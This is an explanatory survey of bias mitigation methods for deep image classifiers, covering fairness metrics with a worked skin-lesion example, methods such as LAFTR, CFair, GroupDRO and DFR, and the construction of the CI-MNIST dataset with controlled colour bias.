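# Comparing bias mitigation methods for deep classifiers: datasets with controlled bias, the effect of architecture, and transfer between models

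## What does it mean to say that one classifier is less biased than another?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Given a photograph of a skin lesion, for example, it outputs "malignant" or "benign". The correct class for an input is called its label. Deep classifiers are neural networks with several layers that learn from labelled examples. They often work better for some groups of people, or some kinds of image, than for others. Researchers have proposed many bias mitigation methods to make classifiers treat these groups more evenly. Some rebalance the data, while others change what training optimises or adjust the trained model's outputs.

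It is hard to tell from published results which bias mitigation method works best. In *VB-Mitigator*, which presents a software framework for comparing these methods, Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2025) attribute much of the difficulty to studies using different datasets and metrics. The difficulty is also partly a more basic one, because "less biased" has several meanings, and the ranking of two classifiers can depend on which meaning is used.

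### Groups, plain training and the two basic networks

A sensitive attribute is a property, such as sex, age or skin type, that should not affect a classifier's behaviour. Many experiments use a harmless substitute, such as the colour of an image's background. In this literature, "group" can mean everyone who shares a value of the attribute (all older patients) or everyone who shares a combination of attribute value and label (all older patients with a malignant lesion). The choice of definition can reverse a result, as the worked example below shows.

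The usual baseline is plain training, whose technical name is empirical risk minimization, or ERM. A network $f$ with adjustable weights $\theta$ makes a prediction for each of $N$ training examples, a loss function $L$ scores how wrong each prediction is, and training searches for the weights that make the average loss smallest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(f(x_i;\theta),\,y_i\big)$$

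Nothing in this formula refers to groups. A group that makes up 1% of the examples supplies 1% of the terms in the average, so a network can reach a very good average while doing badly on that group.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, showed how large the discrepancy can get. They built a dataset, Waterbirds, by placing photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. A network trained in the standard way classified 97.3% of test images correctly on average, but only 60.0% in the group where it did worst. It had classified every training image correctly, including those 56, but too little of what it learned from them carried over to new images like them.

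How a network processes an image depends on its encoder (or backbone), which turns the input into a short list of features. One or two final layers then predict the class from those features. The simplest encoder is a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, which flattens the image into a list of pixel values and gives every pixel its own weight for every unit in the next layer. The textbook chapter *From Fully Connected Layers to Convolutions* points out that flattening discards the information about which pixels are next to each other. An MLP also needs a billion weights to connect a greyscale image of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels to even a modest layer of 1,000 units.

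A convolutional neural network, or CNN, slides small filters across the image instead. A filter that covers 3 by 3 pixels of a greyscale image has nine weights, and the network uses the same nine at every position. A filter that responds to a whisker in one corner therefore responds to the same whisker in any other corner, whereas an MLP has to learn the whisker separately for each place it might appear.

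*Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Algorithms in Representation Learning through Fairness Metrics*, by Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, compares an MLP and a CNN on colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, or 3,072 numbers per image. The first layer of the MLP has 32 units and therefore 98,304 weights, while the first layer of the CNN has 32 filters of 4 by 4 pixels and 1,536 weights. Over all encoder layers, however, the CNN is larger, with roughly 366,000 weights to the MLP's 100,000. An experiment that swaps one for the other therefore changes the network's size as well as how it processes images.

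### Too few examples, or a misleading link

Two different defects in the training data can make a classifier worse for one group. The first is a spurious correlation, a link between label and attribute that holds in the training data but not where people use the model. *Accuracy on the Curve* (2023) gives the example of a network trained to tell cats from dogs on pictures where most cats are indoors and most dogs are outdoors. The network can use the background as a shortcut and classify a dog on a sofa as a cat.

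Now suppose that outdoor pictures are equally rare for cats and dogs. The background no longer helps predict the animal, so the network can't use it as a shortcut. The network may still do worse on outdoor pictures, because it was trained on few of them and they hardly affect the average loss.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, put both into one formula. They treat an input $x$ as a set of core features $x_{\text{core}}$, which make the animal a cat, plus an attribute $a$, such as the background. Bayes' rule then splits the probability of a label into three factors:

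$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{P(x_{\text{core}}\mid y)}{P(x_{\text{core}})}\cdot\frac{P(a\mid y,x_{\text{core}})}{P(a\mid x_{\text{core}})}\cdot P(y)$$

The first factor is the legitimate evidence, and the last is how common the label is. The middle factor is the ratio of how often the attribute occurs with this label to how often it occurs in general, given the same core features. If the background has nothing to do with the animal, this ratio equals 1 and has no effect. A spurious correlation raises it far above 1, and the network then gives "cat" a higher probability whenever the background is a room.

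The formula describes scarcity less well. Yang and colleagues describe scarcity as a distortion of the same middle factor, but that factor stays at 1 when an attribute is equally rare under every label. The harm then comes from having few examples to learn from, which the formula doesn't capture because it only describes true probabilities.

The two defects differ greatly in their effect, at least in simple images. Reddy and colleagues trained networks to tell even from odd handwritten digits on red or blue backgrounds, then tested them on a balanced set. When 1% of the even digits and 1% of the odd digits had a blue background, a CNN with standard training classified 96% of the test images correctly. When 1% of the even digits but 99% of the odd digits had a blue background, its accuracy fell to 56%, close to chance. Both training sets contain the same number of rare images (all blue digits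 in the first, blue even and red odd digits in the second), but colour predicts the answer only in the second.

A scarce group has both a small share of the data and a small absolute number of examples. To separate the two effects, Reddy and colleagues kept the blue group at 0.1% of the data and enlarged the whole dataset by up to a thousand times, until the blue group alone was as large as the original dataset. The plain CNN improved little with the extra images, which points to the small share as its main problem. LAFTR, a mitigation method that trains features with the aim that a second network cannot predict the sensitive attribute from them, did improve, though not to the level it reached on balanced data. This suggests that the small number of examples was part of LAFTR's problem.

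Outside such experiments, datasets usually have several of these defects at once. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as having a spurious correlation, a scarce attribute and unequal classes, and MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, as having only a scarce attribute. A method that improves results on Waterbirds may have corrected for any of its three defects.

### The metrics

Write $Y$ for the true label, $\hat Y$ for the prediction and $A$ for the sensitive attribute, with 1 as the positive class and two values of $A$. Most of the common metrics come from four rates, which anyone with the labels can compute for each group $a$:

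$$\text{positive rate}_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)$$
$$\text{TPR}_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=1,A=a)$$
$$\text{FPR}_a=P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0,A=a)$$
$$\text{accuracy}_a=P(\hat Y=Y\mid A=a)$$

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real positives that the classifier marks as positive. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of real negatives that it marks as positive.

Demographic parity asks for equal positive rates. Its gap is

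$$|\text{positive rate}_0-\text{positive rate}_1|$$

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raised two objections to demographic parity. A lender could satisfy it by choosing borrowers carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the same percentage of each group is approved. If the groups differ in how often the positive label occurs, demographic parity also rules out even a classifier that makes no mistakes.

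They proposed two alternatives that a perfect classifier always satisfies. Equal opportunity asks only for equal true positive rates, so its gap is $|\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1|$. Equalized odds asks for equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. Since that makes two gaps, papers that want a single number have to combine them, and a common choice is the mean:

$$\tfrac12\big(|\text{TPR}_0-\text{TPR}_1|+|\text{FPR}_0-\text{FPR}_1|\big)$$

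The accuracy gap is $|\text{accuracy}_0-\text{accuracy}_1|$. Worst-group accuracy is not a gap at all. It is the lowest accuracy in any group $g$,

$$\min_{g}\ P(\hat Y=Y\mid \text{group}=g)$$

and its value depends on which kind of group the author has in mind. Sagawa and colleagues take the minimum over combinations of label and attribute. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, take it over the values of the attribute alone.

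A classifier can have a small gap between groups and still be a poor classifier. Hardt and colleagues note that a classifier that gives everybody the same answer satisfies equalized odds. A gap can also close because the better-off group gets worse results, which is called levelling down.

### Two hundred patients and two classifiers

In an invented example, two classifiers label photographs of skin lesions from 100 older and 100 younger patients, one lesion per patient. The lesions are malignant in 50 of the older patients and 20 of the younger ones. "Malignant" is the positive class.

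| | Malignant, found | Malignant, missed | Benign, false alarm | Benign, cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier, older patients | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| First classifier, younger patients | 14 | 6 | 8 | 72 |
| Second classifier, older patients | 45 | 5 | 10 | 40 |
| Second classifier, younger patients | 18 | 2 | 16 | 64 |

The first classifier marks 45 + 10 = 55 of the older patients as positive and 14 + 8 = 22 of the younger ones, so its demographic parity gap is 0.55 − 0.22 = 0.33. It finds 45 of 50 malignant lesions in the older group (0.90) and 14 of 20 in the younger (0.70), so its equal opportunity gap is 0.20. Its false positive rates are 10 in 50 (0.20) and 8 in 80 (0.10), a gap of 0.10. The equalized odds gap is the mean of the equal opportunity and false positive rate gaps, which is 0.15. The classifier is correct for 85 older and 86 younger patients, so the accuracy gap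 is 0.01 and the worst-group accuracy is 0.85.

For older patients, the first classifier's accuracy is 0.90 on malignant lesions and 0.80 on benign ones. For younger patients, it is 0.70 on malignant lesions and 0.90 on benign ones. The lowest of the four is 0.70. We calculate the other column in the same way for the second classifier.

| Metric | First classifier | Second classifier | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
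| Demographic parity gap | 0.33 | 0.21 | Second |
| Equal opportunity gap | 0.20 | 0.00 | Second |
| Equalized odds gap (mean) | 0.15 | 0.00 | Second |
| Accuracy gap | 0.01 | 0.03 | First |
| Worst-group accuracy, two age groups | 0.85 | 0.82 | First |
| Worst-group accuracy, four combinations | 0.70 | 0.80 | Second |
| Accuracy over all 200 patients | 0.855 | 0.835 | First |

The second classifier gives the same results as the first for older patients. Among younger patients, it finds four more cancers and raises eight more false alarms. This removes the equalized odds gap but triples the accuracy gap. The two metrics called worst-group accuracy rank the classifiers in opposite orders. Whether the second classifier is less biased depends on how harmful a missed cancer is compared with a needless referral, which none of the metrics in the table measure.

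The demographic parity row may be misleading. A classifier that made no mistakes would mark 50 older and 20 younger patients as positive, a gap of 0.30. The second classifier makes 33 errors but scores better than that on this metric.

The same reversals occur in real comparisons. Tan and colleagues tested a range of methods on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, with wavy hair as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute. Plain training scored 81.91 on equalized odds, where higher is better, with an accuracy gap of 6.76 percentage points. MCDP, which adds a penalty for group differences to the loss, raised the equalized odds score to 89.63 but widened the accuracy gap to 7.52 points. GroupDRO, which minimizes the loss of the worst-off group, narrowed the accuracy gap to 6.31 points but lowered the equalized odds score to 78.73. Reporting only one of the two metrics could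 make either method look like a success.

These figures are also easy to misread because a higher score sometimes means less bias and sometimes more. Tan and colleagues report the accuracy gap as a plain difference, so lower is better, but they report demographic parity and equalized odds as one minus the gap, so higher is better. Their 81.91 therefore means an average gap of 18.09 points. Reddy and colleagues use one minus the gap for all their parity metrics. The first classifier above would score 0.15 on equalized odds in one paper and 0.85 in another. The software by Sarridis and colleagues records whether higher or lower is better for each metric, which is useful when one table mixes both.

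### What a comparison has to hold fixed

Suppose the first classifier was trained normally and the second with a mitigation method. We can attribute the difference between them to the method only if four other things stayed the same.

Whether one classifier is less biased than another depends partly on the data, meaning the training and test images, the amount and kind of bias in them, and how the groups are defined. It also depends on the network, including its size and starting weights.

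Tuning is less straightforward, because using the same settings for every method does not make a comparison fair. Tan and colleagues compared two optimizers (algorithms that update the weights) and found that plain training did better with SGD on CelebA but with Adam on a dataset of skin conditions. A study that uses a single optimizer throughout therefore favours the methods that suit it. The tuning effort must be equal instead, and Tan and colleagues allowed between 100 and 200 trial settings for each pairing of method and dataset.

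The last is the selection rule, which determines which of those trained models goes into the results. Reddy and colleagues reported the best test value that any setting of a method achieved on each metric separately. They did so openly, to show each method at its best without choosing a trade-off between accuracy and fairness. But if the two classifiers above were two settings of a single method, its reported results would be an equalized odds gap of zero and an accuracy of 0.85 in the worse age group, although neither classifier achieves both.

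## How do the methods under comparison work?

Some bias mitigation methods change which examples the network trains on, others change the training loss, and a few adjust a network that is already trained. The methods also differ in what information they need about groups. Nearly all of them act on the encoder or the features it produces, so the same method can behave differently on an MLP and on a CNN.

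### Changing the data

In Waterbirds, the dataset by Sagawa and colleagues, the training images show 3,498 landbirds on land, 1,057 waterbirds on water, 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. Reweighting multiplies the loss of each image by a weight that depends on the size of its group:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_{g_i}\,L\big(f(x_i;\theta),y_i\big),\qquad w_g=\frac{N}{K\,N_g}$$

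Here $N_g$ is the number of images in group $g$ and $K$ is the number of groups. Each waterbird on land gets a weight of 4,795 / (4 × 56), or about 21.4, and each landbird on land gets 0.34. The four groups then have equal influence on the loss.

Resampling achieves the same balance by changing how often each image appears. Oversampling repeats images from the small groups, so the network trains on the same 56 birds repeatedly. Undersampling discards images from the large groups. Keeping 56 from each group would leave only 224 of the 4,795 images.

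The effect of resampling also depends on how groups are defined. Tan and colleagues tune whether it balances the attribute alone or the combinations of attribute and class. Balancing only the backgrounds in Waterbirds would make half of the training images show land, but 98% of the birds on land would still be landbirds, so the background would still predict the class very well. Balancing the four combinations removes the correlation between background and class.

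Neither technique specifies an encoder, but the effect of both depends on how much the encoder can memorize. A network that fits every training image has a loss close to zero on each one, and multiplying that loss by 21.4 still leaves it close to zero. The weights matter more in a network that can't fit every image and has to trade errors in one group against errors in another.

RandAugment applies randomly chosen transformations, such as a rotation, a shift or a change in brightness, to the training images. It uses no group labels, and the loss is the same as in plain training. Tan and colleagues included RandAugment to find out whether more varied data reduces bias without demographic information. They left out the transformations that change colour because skin type was one of their sensitive attributes.

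A network's encoder affects what it learns from transformed images. A CNN applies the same filters at every position, so it should learn less than an MLP from shifted copies of an image.

### LAFTR: hiding the attribute from an adversary

*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) presents LAFTR, a method designed for an organization that prepares features for other companies. Those companies build their own classifiers and may not care about fairness, so LAFTR tries to remove the sensitive attribute from the features themselves.

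Three networks train together. The encoder $f$ turns an input into features, the classifier $g$ predicts the label from them, and the adversary $h$ guesses the attribute from the same features. The full method also has an optional decoder that reconstructs the input, which helps when the features have to serve several tasks. Without it, the objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h}\ \ \alpha\,L_C\big(g(f(x)),y\big)+\gamma\,L_{Adv}\big(h(f(x)),a\big)$$

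$L_C$ is the classification loss and $L_{Adv}$ is the adversary's score, which rises as its predictions of the attribute improve. The coefficient $\gamma$ sets how much weight training gives to hiding the attribute relative to classifying accurately. When $\gamma$ is zero, the encoder and classifier train on the classification loss alone.

Training alternates between two steps. The first updates the encoder and classifier to lower the whole expression while the adversary stays fixed, which improves the classification and makes the attribute harder to predict. The second updates the adversary to predict the attribute better from the new features. *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization* (2022) describes an implementation with a gradient reversal layer, which flips the sign of the adversary's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the same gradient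 that improves the adversary pushes the encoder in the opposite direction.

For demographic parity, the adversary's score is

$$L_{Adv}=1-(\text{err}_0+\text{err}_1)$$

where $\text{err}_a$ is its average error on group $a$. An adversary that flips a coin scores 1 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 0, and a perfect one scores 1. Since the formula averages within each group first, a group with 1% of the data counts as much as one with 99%.

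This score limits how unfair any later classifier can be. If the best possible adversary is wrong about 20% of older patients and 30% of younger ones, the score is 0.5, and no classifier that uses these features can have a demographic parity gap above 0.5.

The proof treats a classifier's output as an adversary's guess of the attribute. The first lesion classifier in the previous section marks 55% of older and 22% of younger patients as positive. If we read "malignant" as a guess of "older", it is wrong about 45% of the older patients and 22% of the younger ones. Its score is 1 − (0.45 + 0.22) = 0.33, which equals its demographic parity gap. The best adversary scores at least as high, so the gap cannot exceed the best adversary's score. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives the true label, and the score uses its errors in all four combinations of attribute and label.

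The guarantee requires the best possible adversary, because a weak one may fail to detect the attribute in features that still contain it. LAFTR's effect therefore depends on how well the adversary matches the encoder. If we replace an MLP encoder with a CNN, the features may encode the attribute differently, and the same adversary may find it easier or harder to detect.

LAFTR may not work mainly by removing information. Reddy and colleagues could often still predict the attribute from the features of networks trained with mitigation methods. They suspect that these methods succeed mostly because their losses balance the groups. If so, LAFTR is partly a form of reweighting. Reddy and colleagues also report training the adversary with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss. Madras and colleagues had avoided cross-entropy because it can mislead the adversary when groups differ in size,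 so two papers that test "LAFTR" may be testing slightly different methods.

### CFair: one adversary per class

Hiding the attribute completely limits accuracy when the positive label is more common in one group. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives the exact limit. If the features are independent of the attribute, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between the groups in how often the positive label occurs. In the lesion example, 50% of older and 20% of younger patients have a malignant lesion, so the error rates must sum to at least 0.30. The first classifier's error rates, 0.15 and 0.14, sum to 0.29, so no classifier built on such features could match it.

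Zhao and colleagues' method, CFair, hides the attribute only within each class. One adversary predicts the age group from the features of benign lesions, and another from those of malignant lesions. The features may still differ between benign and malignant lesions, but malignant lesions from older and younger patients should have similar features. If the feature distributions of the two age groups match perfectly within both classes, every classifier that uses these features satisfies equalized odds.

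CFair also replaces ordinary error with the balanced error rate, the sum of the error rates on the two classes:

$$\text{BER}(\hat Y, Y)=P(\hat Y=0\mid Y=1)+P(\hat Y=1\mid Y=0)$$

A classifier that calls every lesion benign would be right for 65% of the 200 patients, but its balanced error rate would be 1, no better than a coin flip. The full objective, with $h_0$ and $h_1$ as the two adversaries, is

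$$\min_{f,g}\ \max_{h_0,h_1}\ \text{BER}\big(g(f(x)),y\big)-\lambda\Big[\text{BER}_{y=0}\big(h_0(f(x)),a\big)+\text{BER}_{y=1}\big(h_1(f(x)),a\big)\Big]$$

The adversaries minimize the bracketed term by predicting accurately, while the encoder tries to maximize it. Minimizing a count of errors directly is computationally intractable, so Zhao and colleagues use cross-entropy instead and weight each class by the inverse of its frequency. CFair therefore reweights the classes in addition to using adversaries. Comparing it with CFair-EO, a variant that keeps ordinary cross-entropy for the classifier, shows how much the class weights contribute.

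CFair depends on the encoder in the same way as LAFTR, but each of its adversaries has less data. On Waterbirds, the adversary for waterbirds would have only 56 images of waterbirds on land. A large encoder might remove background information from its representations of those 56 images but not from its representations of new ones.

### FFVAE: putting the attribute in its own place

Creager, Madras and colleagues (2019), in *Flexibly Fair Representation Learning by Disentanglement*, keep the attribute but confine it to one part of the features. Their method builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), in which an encoder compresses the input into a short code and a decoder reconstructs the input from that code. FFVAE, the flexibly fair version, splits the code in two. The part $b$ has one number for each sensitive attribute, and $z$ holds everything else. Training maximizes

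$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(x\mid z,b)+\alpha\log p(a\mid b)\big]-\gamma\,D_{KL}\Big(q(z,b)\,\Big\|\,q(z)\prod_j q(b_j)\Big)-D_{KL}\big(q(z,b\mid x)\,\|\,p(z,b)\big)$$

The term $\log p(x\mid z,b)$ rewards accurate reconstruction, and $\alpha\log p(a\mid b)$ rewards accurate prediction of the attribute from $b$. $D_{KL}$ measures how far one probability distribution is from another and equals zero when they are the same. The $\gamma$ term uses $D_{KL}$ to penalize any statistical link between $z$ and $b$, or between the numbers within $b$. The last term keeps the codes close to a simple fixed distribution, as in any VAE.

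The $\gamma$ term is hard to compute directly, so another network estimates it. This network is trained to distinguish real codes from shuffled ones, which combine the $z$ of one image with the $b$ of another. If it can do no better than chance, $z$ and $b$ are independent.

After training, the user deletes $b$, freezes the encoder and trains an ordinary classifier on $z$. If there are several attributes, the user can choose which to delete for each task. The user doesn't need to know a new input's attribute, because the encoder computes $b$ from the input alone.

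FFVAE relies entirely on the encoder to separate the attribute from the rest of the image, which is especially hard when the label and the attribute are correlated. If nearly all blue digits are odd, making $z$ independent of colour also removes much of the information about whether the digit is odd. Reddy and colleagues observed that the $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ terms work against each other on such data, and that training became unstable when $\gamma$ was high. To stabilize it, they used a convolutional encoder and decoder for images. LAFTR and CFair had fully connected encoders, so comparing FFVAE with them also compares different encoders.

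### GapReg: adding the gap to the loss

A simpler approach is to measure the gap during training and penalize it. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, write this method, which Tan and colleagues call GapReg, as

$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x),y)\big]+\lambda\,\Big|\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid A=0\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[f(x)\mid A=1\big]\Big|$$

Here $f(x)$ is a score between 0 and 1, before a cut-off turns it into a decision. Training needs scores because a tiny change in the network's weights changes a score smoothly but usually leaves the decision unchanged. For equalized odds, the penalty measures the gap between groups among actual positives and the gap among actual negatives, then adds the two.

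Equal average scores do not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every older patient gets a score of 0.45, while half of the younger patients get 0.05 and the other half 0.85. Both groups average 0.45, so the penalty is zero. With a cut-off of 0.5, however, the classifier marks half of the younger patients as positive and none of the older ones. The penalty estimate can also be noisy, because training usually computes it on small batches. If a group makes up 1% of the data, a batch of 256 images contains only two or three from that group on average.

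GapReg is closely related to LAFTR. Madras and colleagues show that if the best adversary could see only the classifier's outputs (and the true label, for equalized odds), LAFTR would amount to adding the gap to the loss, as GapReg does. LAFTR is stricter because its adversary sees all the features.

Chuang and Mroueh also derive a formula that shows how the penalty depends on the encoder. They hold the encoder fixed, simplify the loss and square the gap. Let $\delta_{\text{class}}$ be the difference between the average features of the two classes, and $\delta_{\text{group}}$ the difference between the average features of the two groups. Under a very strong penalty, the best final layer points in the direction

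$$\delta_{\text{class}}-\frac{\delta_{\text{group}}\cdot\delta_{\text{class}}}{\|\delta_{\text{group}}\|^2}\,\delta_{\text{group}}$$

The penalty takes the direction that separates the classes and subtracts the part of it that also separates the groups. A weaker penalty subtracts less. The penalty removes nothing useful if the class and group directions are perpendicular in the encoder's features, but leaves nothing to separate the classes if they are parallel.

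### GroupDRO: raising the weight of the worst group

GroupDRO (group distributionally robust optimization) minimizes the highest average loss in any group. Sarridis and colleagues define these groups as combinations of label and attribute. With $L_g(\theta)$ as the average loss over the training images in group $g$, the objective is

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ L_g(\theta)$$

If training used only the worst group at each step, it could jump back and forth between groups. The algorithm by Sagawa and colleagues avoids this by giving each group a weight $q_g$ and changing the weights gradually. With $\eta$ as a step size, the update is

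$$q_g\leftarrow\frac{q_g\,e^{\eta L_g}}{\sum_{g'}q_{g'}\,e^{\eta L_{g'}}}$$

Suppose two groups each have a weight of 0.5, and their losses are 0.2 and 1.2. With a step size of $\eta=1$, the first weight becomes $0.5\,e^{0.2}\approx0.61$ and the second $0.5\,e^{1.2}\approx1.66$. Dividing both by their sum gives 0.27 and 0.73. The network then takes a training step on the loss with these new weights, and the cycle repeats. With a step size of 0.01, the weights would change only to 0.4975 and 0.5025, and reaching 0.27 and 0.73 would take 100 updates at the same losses.

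Ordinary reweighting gives more weight to smaller groups, whereas GroupDRO gives more weight to groups with higher loss. Under GroupDRO, a small group that the network already classifies well therefore gets no extra weight.

The encoder matters because GroupDRO can only respond to differences in training loss, which vanish if the network memorizes the training images. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined GroupDRO with early stopping or a strong penalty on large network weights, both of which limit memorization.

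### Learning from Failure: a deliberately biased helper

GroupDRO requires a group label for each training image. Learning from Failure (LfF) is designed to find the unusual images without these labels. It trains two networks at once on the same class labels. One of them, the helper, has a loss that favours examples it already classifies confidently, which encourages it to rely on whatever pattern is easiest to learn. In the cat and dog pictures described earlier, that pattern may be the background, in which case the helper does badly on dogs on sofas.

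The main network gives each image a weight based on the two losses:

$$w_i=\frac{L_{\text{helper}}(x_i,y_i)}{L_{\text{helper}}(x_i,y_i)+L_{\text{main}}(x_i,y_i)}$$

Suppose an image of a dog on a sofa has a loss of 2.0 in the helper and 0.5 in the main network. Its weight is 2.0 / 2.5 = 0.8. An image of a dog outdoors, with losses of 0.05 and 0.20, gets a weight of 0.2. The main network therefore learns mostly from images where the shortcut fails.

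All of this assumes that the helper learns the shortcut more easily than the real task. Whether it does depends on its encoder. If the encoder learns the shape of a dog as quickly as the background, the helper's mistakes no longer point to dogs on sofas. It may instead misclassify images that are difficult for other reasons, such as blur.

### DFR: retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, argue that plain training often produces good features but a last layer that uses them badly. For example, an encoder trained on Waterbirds may represent both the bird and the background, while the last layer relies too much on the background. Their method, deep feature reweighting (DFR), therefore replaces only the last layer.

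The procedure begins with plain training on the full dataset, without group labels. The user then discards the last layer, freezes the encoder and trains a new last layer on a small set in which all groups are the same size. With $\phi(x)$ as the frozen features, $W$ as the new layer and $\hat D$ as the balanced set, the objective is

$$\min_W\ \frac{1}{|\hat D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in\hat D}L\big(W\phi(x),y\big)+\lambda\|W\|_1$$

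The penalty $\|W\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the weights and pushes many of them to zero, so the new layer can drop unneeded features. To build the balanced set, Kirichenko and colleagues keep every validation image from the smallest group and draw the same number from each of the other groups. Because this discards many images, they repeat the draw ten times and average the resulting layers.

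DFR can use only the features the encoder has already learned. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this limit with images that had a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. When the digit matched the vehicle in every training image, the encoder learned too little about vehicles for a new last layer to identify them reliably. When the match was imperfect, or the bottom half was easier to recognize, the new layer usually worked well. DFR can therefore succeed with one encoder and fail with another trained on the same data if the two learn different features.

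### Different thresholds for different groups

A classifier normally turns its score into a decision with one cut-off, such as 0.5. Threshold adjustment chooses a separate cut-off $t_a$ for each group $a$. For equal opportunity, one version of the problem is

$$\max_{t_0,t_1}\ \text{accuracy}(t_0,t_1)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{TPR}_0(t_0)=\text{TPR}_1(t_1)$$

The two lesion classifiers in the previous section could be the same network with different thresholds. A lower threshold for younger patients could account for both the extra cancers found and the extra false alarms.

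In that example, one new cut-off happened to equalize both the true positive and the false positive rates. When no single cut-off does this, the method of Hardt and colleagues can choose at random between two cut-offs for some members of a group. The user also needs to know the group of every new patient, and Zhao and colleagues point out that this information is often unavailable.

Adjusting thresholds does not change the encoder or how the network ranks people within a group. If the network ranks younger patients' lesions poorly, a lower cut-off can find more of the malignant ones only by also flagging many benign ones. Equalizing both error rates may then require making worse decisions for older patients, which is called levelling down. A better encoder could improve the ranking.

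### What each method needs

A method that trains without group labels may still need them for tuning. Kirichenko and colleagues note that nearly all methods against spurious correlations use validation data with group labels to choose their settings. The entries in the table apply to a user who tunes for fairness in this way.

| Method | Group labels in training | Group labels in validation | Group labels in use | Main extra settings | Extra cost |
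|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling or reweighting | Yes | For tuning | No | Which groups to balance | Very little |
| RandAugment | No | For tuning | No | Number and strength of transformations | Transforming images |
| LAFTR | Yes | For tuning | Only if the encoder takes the attribute as an input | $\gamma$, size of the adversary | One adversary and its updates |
| CFair | Yes | For tuning | No | $\lambda$, size of the adversaries | Two adversaries and their updates |
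| FFVAE | Yes | For tuning | No | $\alpha$, $\gamma$ | Decoder, adversary and a separately trained classifier |
| GapReg | Yes | For tuning | No | $\lambda$, which gap to penalize | Very little |
| GroupDRO | Yes | For tuning | No | $\eta$, strength of regularization | Very little per run |
| Learning from Failure | No | For tuning | No | How strongly to bias the helper | A second network |
| DFR | No | For tuning and for training the last layer | No | $\lambda$ | Retraining one layer |
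| Group thresholds | No | For choosing the thresholds | Yes | Which gap to close | A search over cut-offs |

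## How is a dataset with a known amount of bias built?

Testing how a mitigation method responds to a stronger spurious correlation requires datasets that differ only in the strength of that correlation. Real data rarely provide such datasets. Sagawa and colleagues counted only 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training photographs of CelebA, so gender is a useful shortcut for predicting hair colour. Removing some photographs of blond men would strengthen the shortcut, but it would also shrink that group. Weakening the shortcut would require finding more photographs of blond men or discarding many of the other photographs. If a method then gave different results, the cause could be the correlation, the size of the group or the choice of photographs.

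A constructed bias set avoids this problem because the experimenter decides which attribute each image gets. According to *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026), a key advantage of coloured digits is that the experimenter can set how strongly colour correlates with digit and can recolour any image. If a network classifies the same handwritten 4 differently on red and on blue, colour must be the cause.

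### CI-MNIST

The red and blue digits described earlier come from CI-MNIST (Correlated and Imbalanced MNIST). Reddy and colleagues made it from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits. They call even digits, the positive class, "eligible" and blue backgrounds "unprivileged", but these names don't affect training.

A script first pads each digit at the top and sides, which enlarges the image from 28 by 28 pixels to 32 by 32. It then colours the background red or blue and adds 10% Gaussian noise so that the shade varies. Finally, it draws a grey box of 4 by 4 pixels in the padding, at the top left or top right. The background is a large cue that covers most of the image, while the box is a small one that covers 16 of the 1,024 pixels. The experimenter can link either cue to the label.

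Two pairs of numbers control these links. The first, clr-ratio, gives the shares of even and odd digits that have a blue background. The second, pos-ratio, gives the shares of even and odd digits that have the box on the left. The dataset has 50,000 training images, 10,000 validation images and 10,000 test images. Half of the training and test images show even digits. In the test set, both pairs are always (0.5, 0.5).

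The table shows the training sets that result from different colour settings. The last column gives the accuracy of the best rule that uses only the colour.

| clr-ratio | Even, blue | Even, red | Odd, blue | Odd, red | Colour-only rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 12,500 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 2,500 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 22,500 | 50% |
| (0.01, 0.01) | 250 | 24,750 | 250 | 24,750 | 50% |
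| (0.001, 0.001) | 25 | 24,975 | 25 | 24,975 | 50% |
| (0.1, 0.9) | 2,500 | 22,500 | 22,500 | 2,500 | 90% |
| (0.01, 0.99) | 250 | 24,750 | 24,750 | 250 | 99% |

If the two numbers stay equal as they vary, colour gives no information about the digit, and only the size of the blue group changes. If they always add up to 1, half of all images are blue, and only the correlation between colour and digit changes.

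At (0.1, 0.9), the colour-only rule is "red means even, blue means odd". It correctly classifies 22,500 red even digits and 22,500 blue odd digits, or 90% of the training set. The test set has 2,500 images of each combination, so the same rule correctly classifies 5,000 of 10,000, which is chance accuracy.

This rule labels every red image positive and every blue image negative, so its gaps in demographic parity and equalized odds are both 1, the largest possible. But its accuracy gap is zero, because it labels half of the images of each colour correctly.

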